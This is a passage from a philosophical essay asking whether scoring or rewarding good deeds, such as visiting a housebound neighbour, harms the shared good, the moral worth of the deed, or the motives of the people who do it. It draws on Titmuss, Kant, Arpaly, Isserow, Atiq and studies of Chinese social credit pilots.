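This reply works well for uncles and for the neighbour, who knew the woman for three years before the points came in, but much less well for strangers. A patient who receives blood knows nothing about the donor except the rules under which the donor gave it. The patient can infer some goodwill from those rules if no donors are paid, but has little basis for doing so if all of them are. Archard (2002), in *Selling Yourself*, a defence of Titmuss, similarly argues that the market can influence ties between members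 of a society in a way that it can't influence personal ties. A scoring system might therefore do little damage to friendships, but rather more to people's confidence that strangers are kind.

### When only some people are rewarded

Few schemes reward everyone, so it matters how much of the shared good can survive when some people are paid. Archard describes the loss as one of "imagined community", or social integration, and distinguishes two ways paying some people might affect the rest. In the *contamination of meaning*, an unpaid gift comes to mean something different once others are selling the same thing. In the *erosion of motivation*, people become less willing to give.

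Contamination of the shared gift must be a matter of degree. If a single paid donor were enough to spoil everyone's gift, the shared good would be too fragile to matter much. Titmuss classed 99 per cent of British donors as fully voluntary. The rest were prisoners, who may have been under pressure, but there is no sign that they spoiled the meaning of the farmer's wife's donation. Contamination probably also depends on what people notice. Britain imports plasma from the United States, where donors are routinely paid, and many British donors may never have heard of this.

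In the United States, whole blood is mostly given and plasma is often sold, which suggests that a country can separate giving from selling by assigning them to different goods. According to Stewart, Healy concludes that paid and unpaid donation can work side by side. But Healy also thinks that the blood supply has become too industrial to create the solidarity that Titmuss described. Donations can therefore continue after much of that solidarity has gone, so the number of donors is a poor measure of it.

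A town could copy the American arrangement by scoring litter picking and not visits, but it would need a reason to treat visits as special. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues that the equivalent case for singling out blood is self-defeating. Singer's reason is that blood meets a vital need, which people should not have to buy their way out of. That reason applies at least as well to a housebound man's food, but vital needs are also where a shortage of volunteers does the most damage.

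If the town scores visits but lets people opt out, they can still give unpaid, but few others will know that they do. The woman can tell her neighbour that she has turned down the points, though she may feel awkward saying so. A passer-by who sees her carrying the bags will assume she is earning five points.

### Whether the shared good is distinct

The equal-deeds comparison excludes erosion of motivation, because that is a prediction about future giving. If Titmuss's complaint were only that payment leads to less blood, the reductive view would be right about it. Singer thinks there is more to it. The figures on cost and hepatitis leave open the question "What sort of society do we want?", and Singer counts opportunities for altruism among the things a society can lose.

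A man who needs a transfusion would get the same blood at the same time in either town. But he would know only in the unscored town that it came from strangers who wanted nothing for it. If that knowledge would comfort him, scoring does him a slight but distinct harm, as it does to a neighbour who minds about the discount.

But people can take comfort in a false belief. Suppose the people in the unscored town give only because their neighbours would gossip if they didn't, while each believes that the others give out of concern. Someone who thinks this town is just as good as one where the concern is real values the belief in community. Titmuss's sympathisers would presumably think it worse because they value the concern itself, and they must then accept that a town can lose that concern without anyone noticing. Their position is coherent, and it makes the shared good distinct from future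 giving, but it shows only that something has been lost. To call that loss a harm, they would have to show that living among people who care about one another is good for a person even if that person can't tell.

It is also unclear how widely people shared this good. By Titmuss's own figures, which Stewart repeats, fewer than one in ten of Britain's potential donors gave blood even in the years of growth. The rest took part only as possible patients. Perhaps that is enough, since someone who never gives can still be glad to live where others do, but the phrase "gift relationship" suggests a closer community than this.

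In practice, unlike in the comparison, the deeds are not equal, and the people who go short are often not those who enjoy the sense of community. Haemophiliacs in Britain needed more blood products than the country could supply from its own donors. The health service gave them commercial American products instead, and kept doing so as evidence grew that these were bringing HIV into the country. Titmuss had rightly warned about the safety of bought blood, but unpaid giving had not met these patients' needs either.

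## The view that reward removes the moral worth of the deed

Many people who dislike the town's points have a simpler complaint than Titmuss's worry about what donors and patients share. They think the woman used to deserve credit for the visit, but that it lost its moral worth once it earned her a discount. If a reward gives people the wrong reason to act, a scored deed might be as useful as ever and still be no credit to the person who did it.

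### Kant's shopkeeper

This view usually starts from an example that Immanuel Kant published in 1785. A shopkeeper charges every customer, even a child, the same fair price because cheating would be bad for business. Kant accepted that the shopkeeper does the right thing and that his customers get honest service. But he held that the shopkeeper's action has no moral worth, because it comes neither from duty nor from affection for the customers. By the same reasoning, a man who starts visiting the housebound purely for the points does nothing of moral worth.

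Kant was nearly as strict about kindness, which is awkward for critics of scoring. Some people help others because they enjoy making them happy. Kant thought their actions deserved praise and encouragement but had no true moral worth, because they came from inclination. He imagined such a person so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer touched him. If he still helped, purely from duty, his action would have moral worth for the first time.

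If the woman shopped for the old man for three years because she was fond of him, then on Kant's view her help had no moral worth for the points to remove. The points could remove moral worth only from help that residents gave out of duty. Anyone who thinks a reward removes the moral worth of affectionate help needs an account of moral worth that, unlike Kant's, includes acts done from affection.

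### Acting because it is right, and acting for what makes it right

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, divide recent accounts of moral worth into two camps. Kantians such as Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King hold that an act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Their opponents, including Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, and Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, hold that the person must respond to whatever makes the act right. A woman who shops for her neighbour because she believes she ought to has the motive Kantians require. If she goes because he has no food and can't get to the shop, she meets Arpaly and Markovits's condition, even if she never thinks about duty.

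The Kantians' main argument concerns luck. In Barbara Herman's example, a helpful passer-by sees someone struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and lends a hand. The passer-by might just as easily have been helping a thief, so the help seems to have been right only by accident. Someone who wanted above all to do the right thing would have had a reason to check.

Arpaly replies with the case of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves credit, though he would deny it, because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself and acts on that perception. Wanting to do right is also not always enough. Arpaly imagines an extremist who would like to kill a woman and holds back only because she is Jewish, since he believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not other people. He tries to do the right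 thing and does it, but his reason is unrelated to why it is right.

Isserow (2020), in a paper also called *Moral Worth*, argues that either motive can confer worth. Isserow's main example is a version of Huck who has read some moral philosophy and concluded that slavery is wrong. He still feels contempt for Jim but helps him because it is right. Isserow thinks he deserves credit for questioning his feelings and overcoming them. The equivalent in the town is a woman who finds the old man tiresome but shops for him every week because she thinks she should. It would be harsh to deny credit to her or to a woman who goes because she likes him, so Isserow's position seems right for judging ordinary help.

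On any of these accounts, a discount is the wrong sort of motive. Isserow describes a man, Arthur, who has promised to help a friend move house and is about to pretend to be ill to get out of it. Then he learns that the friend's new housemate is influential in his industry, and he rushes over to impress her. He keeps his promise, but Kantians and their opponents agree that he deserves no praise for it.

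If a town's points scheme always rewarded the most useful deed, self-interest would no longer lead people to act badly, but those who acted for the points would deserve no more credit than before. Such a scheme would work like the invisible hand in a world Arpaly considers, which makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. Even in that world, the fair dealing of Kant's shopkeeper seems accidental, in the way that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident.

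### From the offer to the motive

The argument against scoring then runs as follows:

1. An act has moral worth only if the person does it from a morally relevant motive.
2. A scoring system gives people a self-interested motive for good deeds.
3. Self-interest is not a morally relevant motive.
4. So good deeds have no moral worth once a town scores them.

The trouble is in step 2. A scoring system offers people a benefit, but the benefit becomes their motive only if they act in order to get it. Herman draws a similar distinction, as Isserow (2022) explains in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*. For Kantians like Herman, a desire that favours an act does not become a motive until the person adopts it as a reason for acting. The woman could want a lower heating bill, know that the visit will lower it, and still go only because her neighbour needs his groceries.

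Some philosophers doubt that this is possible. Isserow quotes Lewis White Beck, who saw an open contradiction in having two motives for an act, each strong enough to produce it, and acting on only one. If desires are simply causes, it is hard to see how a strong one could favour the visit and contribute nothing to it. Isserow doesn't try to settle the dispute. Even if Beck is right, a desire for the discount would only join the visitor's concern for her neighbour, and it would take something more to replace that concern. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than step 4, namely that deeds people do only for the points have no moral worth.

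### Four versions of the neighbour case

To judge whether the woman's visit still has moral worth, we can ask what moved her or what she would have done without the reward. Gold's work on donors suggested the second question as a rough test. The two tests usually agree, but in some versions of her story they give different results.

1. She doesn't know about the points. The council takes her visits from her neighbour's care records and credits them to her automatically.
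2. She knows about the points and is indifferent to them.
3. She would stop visiting if the points stopped.
4. She would carry on without the points, but she enjoys them.

If a woman doesn't know that her town awards points for her visits, the points can't have motivated her, and she would have made the visits without them. The town may have wronged her by logging the visits in secret, but that can't reduce the credit she deserves. So a scored deed can have as much moral worth as an unscored one.

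The same is true if she is indifferent, though it is harder to be sure that she is. Kant thought it always doubtful whether anyone had acted purely from duty, because self-love may have influenced them without their noticing. She might wonder about her own motives when the heating bill arrives. The points have given her one more motive to suspect, but she had grounds for doubt before the scheme too, since she may have enjoyed thinking of herself as a good neighbour.

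If she would stop without the points, it matters why. She may no longer care whether the old man eats and go only for the discount, in which case she fails both tests. Or she may go because he needs food, but heating has become so expensive that without the discount she would have to work on the morning she shops. In that case, it seems right to judge her by her actual motive. Hardly anyone would say that a hospital volunteer deserves no credit because she would have to stop volunteering if the hospital no longer refunded her bus fare.

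Isserow (2018), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, explains why the other test is appealing. Suppose someone dives into dangerous rapids to save a pet poodle. The rescuer deserves no less credit if they would not have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. It seems to matter much more if they would not have jumped in without an audience. Isserow's explanation is that this matters only as evidence, because it suggests that the rescuer wanted admiration all along. What the woman would do without the points is evidence of the same kind. If she would not do the deed without them, that counts heavily against her if the discount is worth pennies to her, and much less if she is poor.

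The woman who enjoys the points usually passes both tests. Enjoying a reward is different from acting for it, and Arpaly remarks that only quite a thorough hedonist would think pleasure is the sole motive of every act that brings it. But suppose over the year she has stopped thinking about her neighbour on the way to the shop, and now goes to reach 300 points. If the scheme closed, she would remember why she started and keep going. She therefore passes the test of what she would have done unrewarded, even though concern for him no longer motivates her.

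An example from Isserow's 2022 paper suggests how to judge her. Two students, Beth and Don, have to complete a project together. Don does nothing, and when the project earns a high grade, he assures Beth that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. He may be telling the truth, but he deserves no credit for the project. Isserow uses the example against the idea that a background commitment to duty can give an act moral worth without helping to bring it about. The example counts equally against the idea that a dormant concern for one's neighbour can do so.

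She probably visits the old man both for the town's points and out of concern for him. Richard Henson proposes, in a view Isserow discusses, that an act with several motives can have moral worth if the motive of duty would have been enough by itself. Herman objects that two motives may favour the right act only by coincidence. The points and the old man's needs both favour a visit when he wants a bag of groceries, but they conflict when he wants her to stay all afternoon and she could earn more by visiting four other homes. Isserow replies to this kind of worry that people can deserve credit for what they do without being reliable in every similar situation. But in the 2018 paper, Isserow sets aside cases that mix laudable motives with less laudable ones, so the claim that duty and concern can each confer moral worth doesn't settle how much worth an act has when it is done for both concern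 and points.

The most promising answer is that credit comes in degrees. Tal and Tierney report Markovits's view that a right act has moral worth to the degree that the person's motives match the reasons that justify it. If the woman goes mainly because he is hungry and slightly because of the points, she deserves most of the credit. The idea is clear enough, even though nobody, including her, could measure the proportions.

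Arpaly uses a different scale, the depth of the person's concern. A woman gets a call from a charity one Sunday morning, thinks "why not?", and gives because her credit card is within reach of the bed. She acts for a moral reason but deserves little praise, since almost anything would have stopped her. On this account, what the neighbour's visitor would do without the points affects how much praise she deserves, though not whether she deserves any. Isserow objects even to that, because it means judging the visitor partly on things she has not done. Arpaly's scale does fit the way people talk about commitment, and on it the visitor's three years of unpaid shopping count strongly in her favour.

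### Whether a rewarded organ donor can be an altruist

*Altruism and reward*, a reply to the Nuffield Council's proposal to pay for organ donors' funerals, takes a much less forgiving view. It argues that altruism is "not motivationally compatible" with a reward offered as an incentive for donation. The Council had reasoned that people often help others from mixed motives, so a donor could respond to the payment and still be altruistic. The article replies that several kinds of mixed motive the scheme may prompt don't meet the Council's own definition of altruism.

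Whether an act with mixed motives counts as altruistic can depend on how altruism is defined. Suppose a man registers as an organ donor partly to help patients waiting for a kidney and partly to get help with his funeral costs, and neither reason alone would have been enough. His registration is altruistic if altruism only has to be among his reasons, but not if it has to be enough on its own to produce the act. His neighbour had been meaning to register for years and did so when a leaflet about the funeral money reminded her. Her registration is altruistic on either definition, provided the money didn't influence her decision.

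The possibility of impure mixtures shows that some rewarded donors would fall short, but reward and moral worth are incompatible only if all of them would. That could be true only if anyone who expects a reward must be acting for it, and the indifferent woman in the town is a counterexample.

A funeral payment is also an odd test of self-interest, because the donor will be dead when it arrives. A woman who registers to spare her children the bill is in a sense an altruist, because she acts for their sake. But saving her children money isn't what makes it right to give a stranger a kidney, so on Markovits's account she would deserve little credit for the donation as such if that were her only reason. Conversely, the resident who finds the old man tiresome and visits out of duty isn't acting from altruism, but on the Kantian accounts and on Isserow's she can still deserve credit. So even if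 rewards and altruism were incompatible, a rewarded deed might keep some moral worth.

### Whether missing credit harms anyone

Suppose the argument succeeds in at least one case, and the woman now visits her neighbour only for the discount. If the visits themselves are the same, the neighbour is no worse off, just as a child who pays a fair price loses nothing through the shopkeeper's motives. If someone is worse off, it must be the woman. She has stopped earning credit, but she keeps the credit for her first three years, and nobody is withholding anything she now deserves.

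She may even receive praise that she hasn't earned. Tal and Tierney quote Susan Wolf's remark that undeserved praise tends to be "just a harmless mistake", whereas undeserved blame is an injustice. By that standard, the resident with a grievance is the one who still visits out of kindness but whose neighbours say she does it for the points. Her visits still have their full moral worth, so her complaint is about the lack of recognition.

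Many scored deeds also involve no loss of moral worth. The man on the next street had no visitor before the scheme. If someone now brings him groceries purely for the discount, the visits have no moral worth, but they have not replaced any that did. He gets his groceries, and the town has as much creditable kindness as before. Only a change of motive in people who already helped could reduce it.

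A scheme might even increase the moral worth of a deed. Isserow discusses Henson's comparison of moral worth to a battle citation, awarded for winning a hard fight against contrary inclinations. Before the scheme, the woman who stayed all afternoon gave up her free time. Now she also gives up the points she could have earned at four other doors, so staying is better evidence of her concern. But nobody would recommend points on the grounds that they give good people temptations to resist. This suggests that a town shouldn't try to maximise the total amount of moral worth, and that a fall in the total is by itself a weak objection.

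Like Ross, Arpaly separates the credit for an act from the merits of the act. Two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant advised it. Their gifts are equally desirable, though only the first donor deserves much praise. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, similarly held that motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action but much to do with the worth of the agent. A defender of the reductive view can therefore accept that scored visits often lack moral worth and still deny that the scored town is any worse. Markovits, however, argues that utilitarians would struggle to find an equally plausible account of worth. If that is right, it counts against utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that the points have harmed anyone.

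Kant's view does not show that anyone is harmed either. He held that a good will is the supreme good and the condition of every other, but also that developing one could reduce a person's happiness to nothing without defeating nature's purpose. On that view, someone can have great moral worth and a miserable life, so the woman could lose moral worth without becoming any less happy. A Kantian would call the loss serious, perhaps the most serious there is, but would need a further argument to call it a harm.

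One possible premise comes from Isserow, who suggests that people value acts of kindness and generosity for their own sake, and not only because such acts help to make people kind. A charismatic candidate who visits a hospital may cheer up the patients, but if he came for the votes, the visit lacks something that people value. If this is right, the scored town has less of something good whenever people act for points instead of out of concern, and the two towns are not equally good, contrary to the reductive view. This loss would be a harm only if acting out of concern is also good for the woman herself.

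People earn moral worth one act at a time, so the credit the woman deserves for a particular visit can't show that she has been harmed. Isserow (2022) describes the Don, a thoroughly selfish man who hears a child crying in a collapsing building and runs in out of compassion. Isserow argues that he deserves credit for the rescue whatever the rest of his life is like. By the same reasoning, the woman could visit for the points one week and for her neighbour's sake the next, and deserve full credit for the second visit. If she has been harmed, the harm is more likely to lie in what she has come to care about over the years than in a lack of credit for any one visit.

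## The view that losing good motives harms the person

Atiq offers the fullest direct argument that incentives can harm people through what they come to care about. He calls the usual complaint about crowding out an internal critique, because it judges an incentive by whether it achieves its purpose. His own critique is external. It separates what is good for society from what is good for the person who acts, so an incentive can succeed by the first measure and fail her by the second. The argument has five steps:

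1. People have considered preferences about which motives to have, and living with the motives they value is part of a good life for them.
2. Caring about something good for its own sake is a fitting response to it, so these preferences are more than personal taste.
3. Some valuable relationships, such as friendship, consist partly of motives.
4. Incentives take away occasions for exercising these motives, and motives weaken without exercise.
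5. So incentives can make people worse off even if their behaviour improves.

### Wanting to go on caring

Atiq rejects the cynical view that the woman who visits out of concern and the man who visits for the discount both just want to feel better, and that it therefore can't matter which motives people have. The reply uses a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone with an itch wants it to stop, and doesn't mind whether scratching or medicine stops it. But someone who wants their family to be financially secure would not settle for a false belief that they are, or for losing the wish. The woman's concern is of this second kind, since it will be satisfied only if the old man actually has food.

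People also have desires about their desires, which Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't. The woman wants to help her neighbour and, if she thought about it, would probably want to keep wanting to. Atiq follows Frankfurt in holding that a desire is more stable and more central to who someone is when that person wants to have it.

Atiq borrows a method from Mill to argue that some motives are better to have than others. Mill ranked pleasures by appealing to people who had experienced both kinds. Atiq expects most people to recoil from a life without kindness, a sense of duty or intellectual curiosity, partly because caring about something gives them experiences they would otherwise miss. Someone who doesn't care about music can sit through a concert and miss what the rest of the audience enjoys. Similarly, a visitor who has stopped caring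 about the old man may be bored by his stories.

Atiq relies here on introspection, not a survey. People may well exaggerate how much they value kindness, as Titmuss's donors may have exaggerated how kind they were. But people tend to exaggerate qualities they would like to have, so even exaggerated answers are some evidence for the first premise.

### Why caring is fitting

The second premise comes from Thomas Hurka, who argues in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010) that loving a good thing for itself is a further good, and that hating a bad thing for itself is also good. Loving something includes wanting it, seeking it and taking pleasure in it. If it is good for the old man to be comfortable, it is also good that the woman wants him to be, whether or not she ever thinks of his comfort as a moral matter.

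A motive's value doesn't depend on results. Hurka uses Henry Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who brings a case out of personal malice. Convicting the defendant may protect the public, so prosecuting may be right, but the motive is still vicious.

A woman's own warmth is good too, so on Hurka's account it is fitting for her to want a lower heating bill, and wanting it is not malicious. But concern should also be proportionate. Hurka holds that someone who could give a small pleasure to one person or a pleasure ten times greater to another should ideally want the second ten times as much. If the woman comes to care more about saving a few pence than about whether a man eats, her concerns are badly out of proportion. Introducing a selfish motive therefore does damage only if the motive grows out of proportion to what is at stake.

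So far this shows only that a world where she cares is better, not that it is better for her. *Virtue Is a Great Moral Good*, a reply to Hurka's criticisms of Aristotelians, explains that they hold that virtue contributes to a person's welfare, though its value is more than that. Hurka (2009), in *Virtue as Loving the Good*, takes as his main opponent Sidgwick, who argued that only pleasure is good in itself. A hedonist would say that the woman is worse off only if caring was more pleasant than not caring. It may have been, since Atiq cites experiments by Deci and Ryan in which intrinsic motivation improved people's well-being, but on this view the harm would depend on how she happens to feel.

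Atiq's own argument combines the first two premises. Someone who thinks other people's welfare matters feels some pressure to care about it for its own sake, and to want to be a person who does. If she loses that concern, she loses something she had good reason to want for herself. The argument is persuasive for people who do want to be that kind of person. But it implies that a resident who never cared what kind of person he was would lose less. That seems odd, though perhaps no odder than the idea that someone can suffer a harm they would never object to.

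### What friendship consists of

Suppose a friend who used to like and respect you now keeps in touch only because you are useful to his career. He still calls as often and remembers your birthday. Atiq thinks this change makes the friendship impossible, not just worse, because friendship consists partly of how friends regard each other. Atiq can therefore say that motives matter because friendship matters, without treating them as a means to friendship.

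After three years of Saturdays, the woman and the old man may well be friends. If she now comes only for the discount, each of them has lost a friend, even if neither has noticed. This is the easiest part of the argument to accept, because hardly anyone doubts that friendship is good for the people in it. But it applies to few of the deeds a town might score. Picking up litter doesn't involve a friendship, and most blood donors never meet the patients they help. Atiq extends the point to the good will and respect that people in a society show one another, but a stranger's loss of good will harms each of the others much less than losing a friend does.

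### How the change happens

Aristotle's idea that people become just by practice seems to count against Atiq, since people in both towns do the same acts. Atiq replies that people can practise different things while doing the same act. Someone who pursues a goal for its own sake has occasion to think about why it matters, which strengthens her motive. An incentive turns her attention to something else. If the woman used to walk to the shop wondering whether the old man's cough was better, and now adds up her points on the way, she is no longer practising concern for him.

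The passage from Mill that opens Atiq's article makes a similar point about neglect. Mill called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant, easily killed", sometimes by lack of nourishment alone. He thought that people often take to inferior pleasures because they have lost access to the better ones, or the ability to enjoy them, rather than by choice.

The woman may never choose to stop caring about her neighbour. Suppose that when the scheme opened, an official had offered her a deal: she would never miss a visit and her heating would be cheaper, but within five years she would not care whether her neighbour lived or died. She would surely have refused. The points could have the same effect without anyone asking her. Atiq stresses that people don't constantly check their motives and tend to notice a change in their habits only once it has set in.

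By then she may not mind the change, though she would have hated it beforehand, so it isn't obvious which of her opinions should count. Atiq looks for an answer in the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that people can regard a new outlook as progress when they have lived through the change and understand it as correcting an error. To see her change that way, the woman would have to conclude that she had been wrong to care about the old man, and she hasn't discovered that she was. But a man who cut down his visits after realising that he was neglecting his children could honestly say that he had learned something.

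Taylor's test alone would count too many changes as harmful. Someone who drifts from chess to gardening hasn't corrected an error, but nobody thinks the change has harmed him. The woman's case must differ because nothing equally worthwhile has replaced her concern, whereas gardening is as fitting an interest as chess. So Atiq needs the second premise here too, and anyone who rejects it will find it hard to say why a change she no longer regrets was bad for her.

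### Whistleblowers and donors

One of Atiq's examples is the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law that offers large financial rewards to employees who report wrongdoing by their firms. Suppose an accountant who discovers that her employer is cheating its customers would report the fraud on the same day, with the same evidence, with or without a reward. The customers are equally well protected either way. But Atiq worries that if rewards crowd out ethical reasons for reporting, people in business will depend even more on financial interests, and may have reason to regret it.

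The example doesn't fit his account of habit well. Most employees never discover a serious fraud, so reporting one can't be how they practise being decent. A more plausible claim is that a standing offer changes how everyone in the firm thinks about wrongdoing they hear of, including people who never report anything. An employee who notices something odd in the accounts may start to wonder how much reporting it would pay. That is possible, but the accountant's colleagues make many small decisions about honesty every week with no reward on offer, and these seem likely to matter more to their characters.

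Charitable giving is a better example because people do it regularly. American donors can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income. If a donor whose tax rate is 30 per cent gives $100 to a food bank, her tax bill falls by $30, so the gift costs her $70. Atiq suggests that this saving may be enough to change the motives of people who would otherwise have given purely from altruism. People who get used to treating gifts as a way to save money may become less generous, or their relationships with the people they help may become less valuable.

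But the donor would still have been $70 better off if she had given nothing. An ordinary deduction can't give a purely selfish person enough reason to donate, so a donor needs some other motive as well. Atiq notes that some taxpayers can combine a gift with other transactions and come out ahead, and in those cases the tax benefit could replace generosity altogether. This suggests a rough way to compare schemes, by whether the reward is worth more than what the person gives up. If it is worth less, the person still needs another motive. If a heating discount is worth more to the visitor than her lost morning, she could make the visit without any kindness.

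Atiq also thinks that tax law can improve people's motives. Some rich people regard supporting the poor as an optional kindness. If they owe that support to fellow citizens as equals, they are making a moral mistake, and a tax that they pay out of respect for the law would help to correct it. Atiq suggests that even paying from fear of punishment might be better than giving out of condescending pity. So he doesn't always prefer intrinsic motives to extrinsic ones. A visitor who enjoys feeling superior to a housebound man might be better company if earning points led her to think of the visit as ordinary work.

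### The good that people still do

Atiq thinks Sandel's corruption argument does not clearly separate judgements about what an act achieves from judgements about why someone did it. In his view, the customers whose money the accountant saved are just as safe as if she had wanted nothing for it. He also says Sandel gives no systematic account of what makes some motives higher than others, and proposes using people's considered preferences instead.

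Atiq claims that losing good motives is a real harm, which lawmakers should take into account when they decide what to reward and how. He does not conclude that governments should stop using incentives. He says that someone could accept the whole argument and still insist on incentives because they do so much good.

One way Atiq suggests to reduce this harm is to replace precise rules with standards. A rule might tell police officers exactly where they may detain a suspect while they search his house, whereas a standard might tell them to detain him as soon as is reasonably practicable. Officers who follow the standard have to think about what is reasonable, and Atiq believes that this practice helps preserve better motives. A town could similarly ask its volunteers to stay for as long as their neighbours need them. But it could not easily award points for that, because a score needs a rule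 that an office can apply. If Atiq is right, scoring systems are a particularly risky kind of incentive.

### If the motive never weakens

Everything so far assumes that rewards weaken good motives, and they may not. In *Money That Costs Too Much*, a review of the legal debate, Underhill (2019) describes most worries about crowding out in law as speculative, because so few field studies have examined particular policies. If the woman cares about the old man as much after five years of points as she did before, the points haven't harmed her in the way Atiq describes.

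Atiq can accept this, since he is trying to explain why crowding out is bad where it happens, not to predict where it will happen. His argument is therefore a conditional warning, which is less than critics of scoring usually want. But it applies to some people whom a study of existing volunteers would miss. A child who has earned points for every kindness since she was six may have no earlier motive for the points to crowd out, but Atiq also worries that people under incentives may fail to develop a rich enough set of reasons for acting. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who grew up with scoring and people who didn't.

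### Kindness elsewhere

If motives need exercise, the woman has plenty of chances to exercise hers through kindnesses the town doesn't reward, such as listening to a friend whose marriage is ending or letting someone with one item go ahead in a queue. Underhill discusses the work of Ian Ayres, who, like Arrow, thinks rewards for less important tasks may save motivation for the things people really care about.

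This is a good reply to the claim that a single narrow scheme will ruin people's characters, but it is less convincing if the effects of a reward spread. Underhill reports the economist Bruno Frey's idea of motivational spillover, in which people who receive rewards in one area become less willing to act without them in others. Frey's example is pollution charges, which may work well where they apply but leave people less careful about the environment elsewhere. The danger is greatest when the activities depend on the same motive or involve the same authority, as they would if the town rewarded visits and also hoped that residents would clear each other's snow without a reward.

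Underhill also points out that people may acquire a taste for incentives, which would make later incentives more effective. A council that found its residents less willing to clear snow would then have a reason to score snow clearing too, and each addition would leave fewer chances for unrewarded kindness. So the strength of the objection depends on how much of life the town scores. Even if each scheme were harmless on its own, together they could still do the harm Atiq fears, and it would then be hard to say which scheme was to blame.

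### Rewards that start a habit

A man who has never helped anyone starts helping an old man to earn points. By the following winter he likes the old man, worries when he coughs, and has stopped filling in the form to claim the points. He has become kinder through practice, as Aristotle's teaching suggests he might. Rewards might also weaken bad motives. Underhill suggests that paying people to treat others well could crowd out prejudice, though her preliminary test unexpectedly found that incentives may make people more susceptible to implicit bias.

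Atiq's account of attention allows for the man's improvement. He first visited to earn points, and then the old man gave him something better to think about. Such a change is most likely when visitors have time to get to know the person they help, and least likely when the scheme rewards them for hurrying to the next house.

The points are a risk for the woman, who already cared about her neighbour, but not for the man, who had no such concern to lose. She might, however, come to care more if she took the points as a sign of appreciation. Whether scoring improves or damages character in a town therefore depends partly on how kind people already are. A town with many unpaid volunteers has the most to lose, and a town where people don't visit each other has very little. This also suggests offering points to newcomers for a few months and then ending them, though anyone who never came to care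 would presumably stop helping at the same time.

### Preserving virtue at someone else's expense

Suppose a regulator refuses to reward whistleblowers because it wants accountants to keep their sense of decency. A fraud then runs for two more years, and several hundred pensioners lose their savings. Even if the policy protected the accountants' characters, the pensioners would be right to feel that the regulator had its priorities wrong.

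Williams called a related fault moral self-indulgence. In the unpublished conference paper *Virtue, Virtuous Activity, and Moral Self-Indulgence*, Um (2015) quotes him as saying that the self-indulgent person's thought "focuses disproportionately upon the expression of his own disposition". Someone who gives money to a homeless boy mainly to be generous is focused on the wrong person. Hurka explains the mistake with the principle that an attitude to something good or bad always has less value than the thing itself. The woman's concern for the old man's dinner is good, but the dinner matters more, so on this principle it would be wrong to let him go hungry to preserve her concern.

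Um objects to Hurka's comparison. In Um's view, virtue is a disposition, with no actual value until someone exercises it, so a benevolent person who slept through her whole life would have done no good even to herself. The value belongs to the activity as a whole, including the person who benefits. If Julie gives her friend Chan £500 because she cares about him, that is worth much more than Chan's finding £500 in the street, though he is just as pleased either way. Um thinks that nobody can measure the value of such an activity against that of pleasure alone. But Um does not claim that a headache with a compassionate friend is always better than no headache, so neither view gives a town a reason to leave people in need for the sake of its volunteers' characters.

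Atiq has a good answer to the charge of self-indulgence. The charge concerns what the town should do, not whether the woman has suffered a harm. In the equal-deeds comparison, nobody goes without dinner for the sake of her virtue. Whether the concern is self-indulgent also depends on who has it. The woman would be self-indulgent if she stopped visiting to keep her own motives pure. But a parent who worries that a child paid for every kindness will become mercenary is thinking about the child, and a council can worry about its residents in the same way.

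The objection is still decisive in the pensioners' case, and in that of the man on the next street if points are the only way to find him a visitor. It is much weaker in a town where almost everyone who claims the points was already visiting, because the points produce few extra dinners to weigh against what those visitors may lose.

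## The view that compulsory scoring takes away freedom and judgement

The arguments so far mostly concern schemes in which the woman with the housebound neighbour can leave the form blank. In an enforced reward system she can't, or would suffer seriously for doing so. Critics complain that she loses the freedom to choose whether to help, and that officials decide for her what counts as helping. Local governments in China have run the best-known schemes of this kind, though people elsewhere often misdescribe them.

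### What Chinese cities have scored

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied the rulebook of Meritown, their name for a city of a million people in northeast China. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, describes the scheme. Every adult starts with 1,000 points. Of the 389 items in the 2019 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them. The city uses the totals to sort residents into eight levels, from AAA to D. Residents at the top get discounts on their heating bills, and those at the bottom face police monitoring. Traffic police and banks supply some of the data, while village and residential committees report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of rubbish.

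About two thirds of the offences already broke some law or regulation, but the rest go beyond the law. Schoolteachers lose 20 points for working as private tutors, and the head of a company can lose 50 if it goes bankrupt. Officials also revised the table to suit their campaigns. During the pandemic they took ten points from people who didn't wear a mask and gave 100 to people who helped with disease control. Urban residents get 48 per cent of the opportunities to earn points, while rural residents get 6 per cent.

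China as a whole does not give each citizen a single score, though many people believe it does. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from a German institute that studies China, finds that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan. The national system consists mainly of files on legal compliance and blacklists of serious offenders, and its main targets are companies. In 28 model cities, officials had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to 0.5 per cent of the population, mostly for refusing to pay debts or fines that they could afford. SCCEI counts only 19 cities, out of about 330, that ever scored residents' general conduct.

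MERICS also reports that cities had closed their points pilots or made them voluntary. It compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes. Only about 5 per cent of residents in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu joined. According to MERICS's *China's social credit score*, the central government had stated by 2019 that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province with a well-known scheme, issued new rules in 2021 under which people had to apply to join and could only benefit from joining.

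This is hard to reconcile with Meritown, where the 2019 rules covered every adult and officials added new penalties during the pandemic. Perhaps the central government's instructions reached some places late. Compulsory scoring of ordinary conduct did exist in China, but only in a few places, and many of the pilots have since ended.

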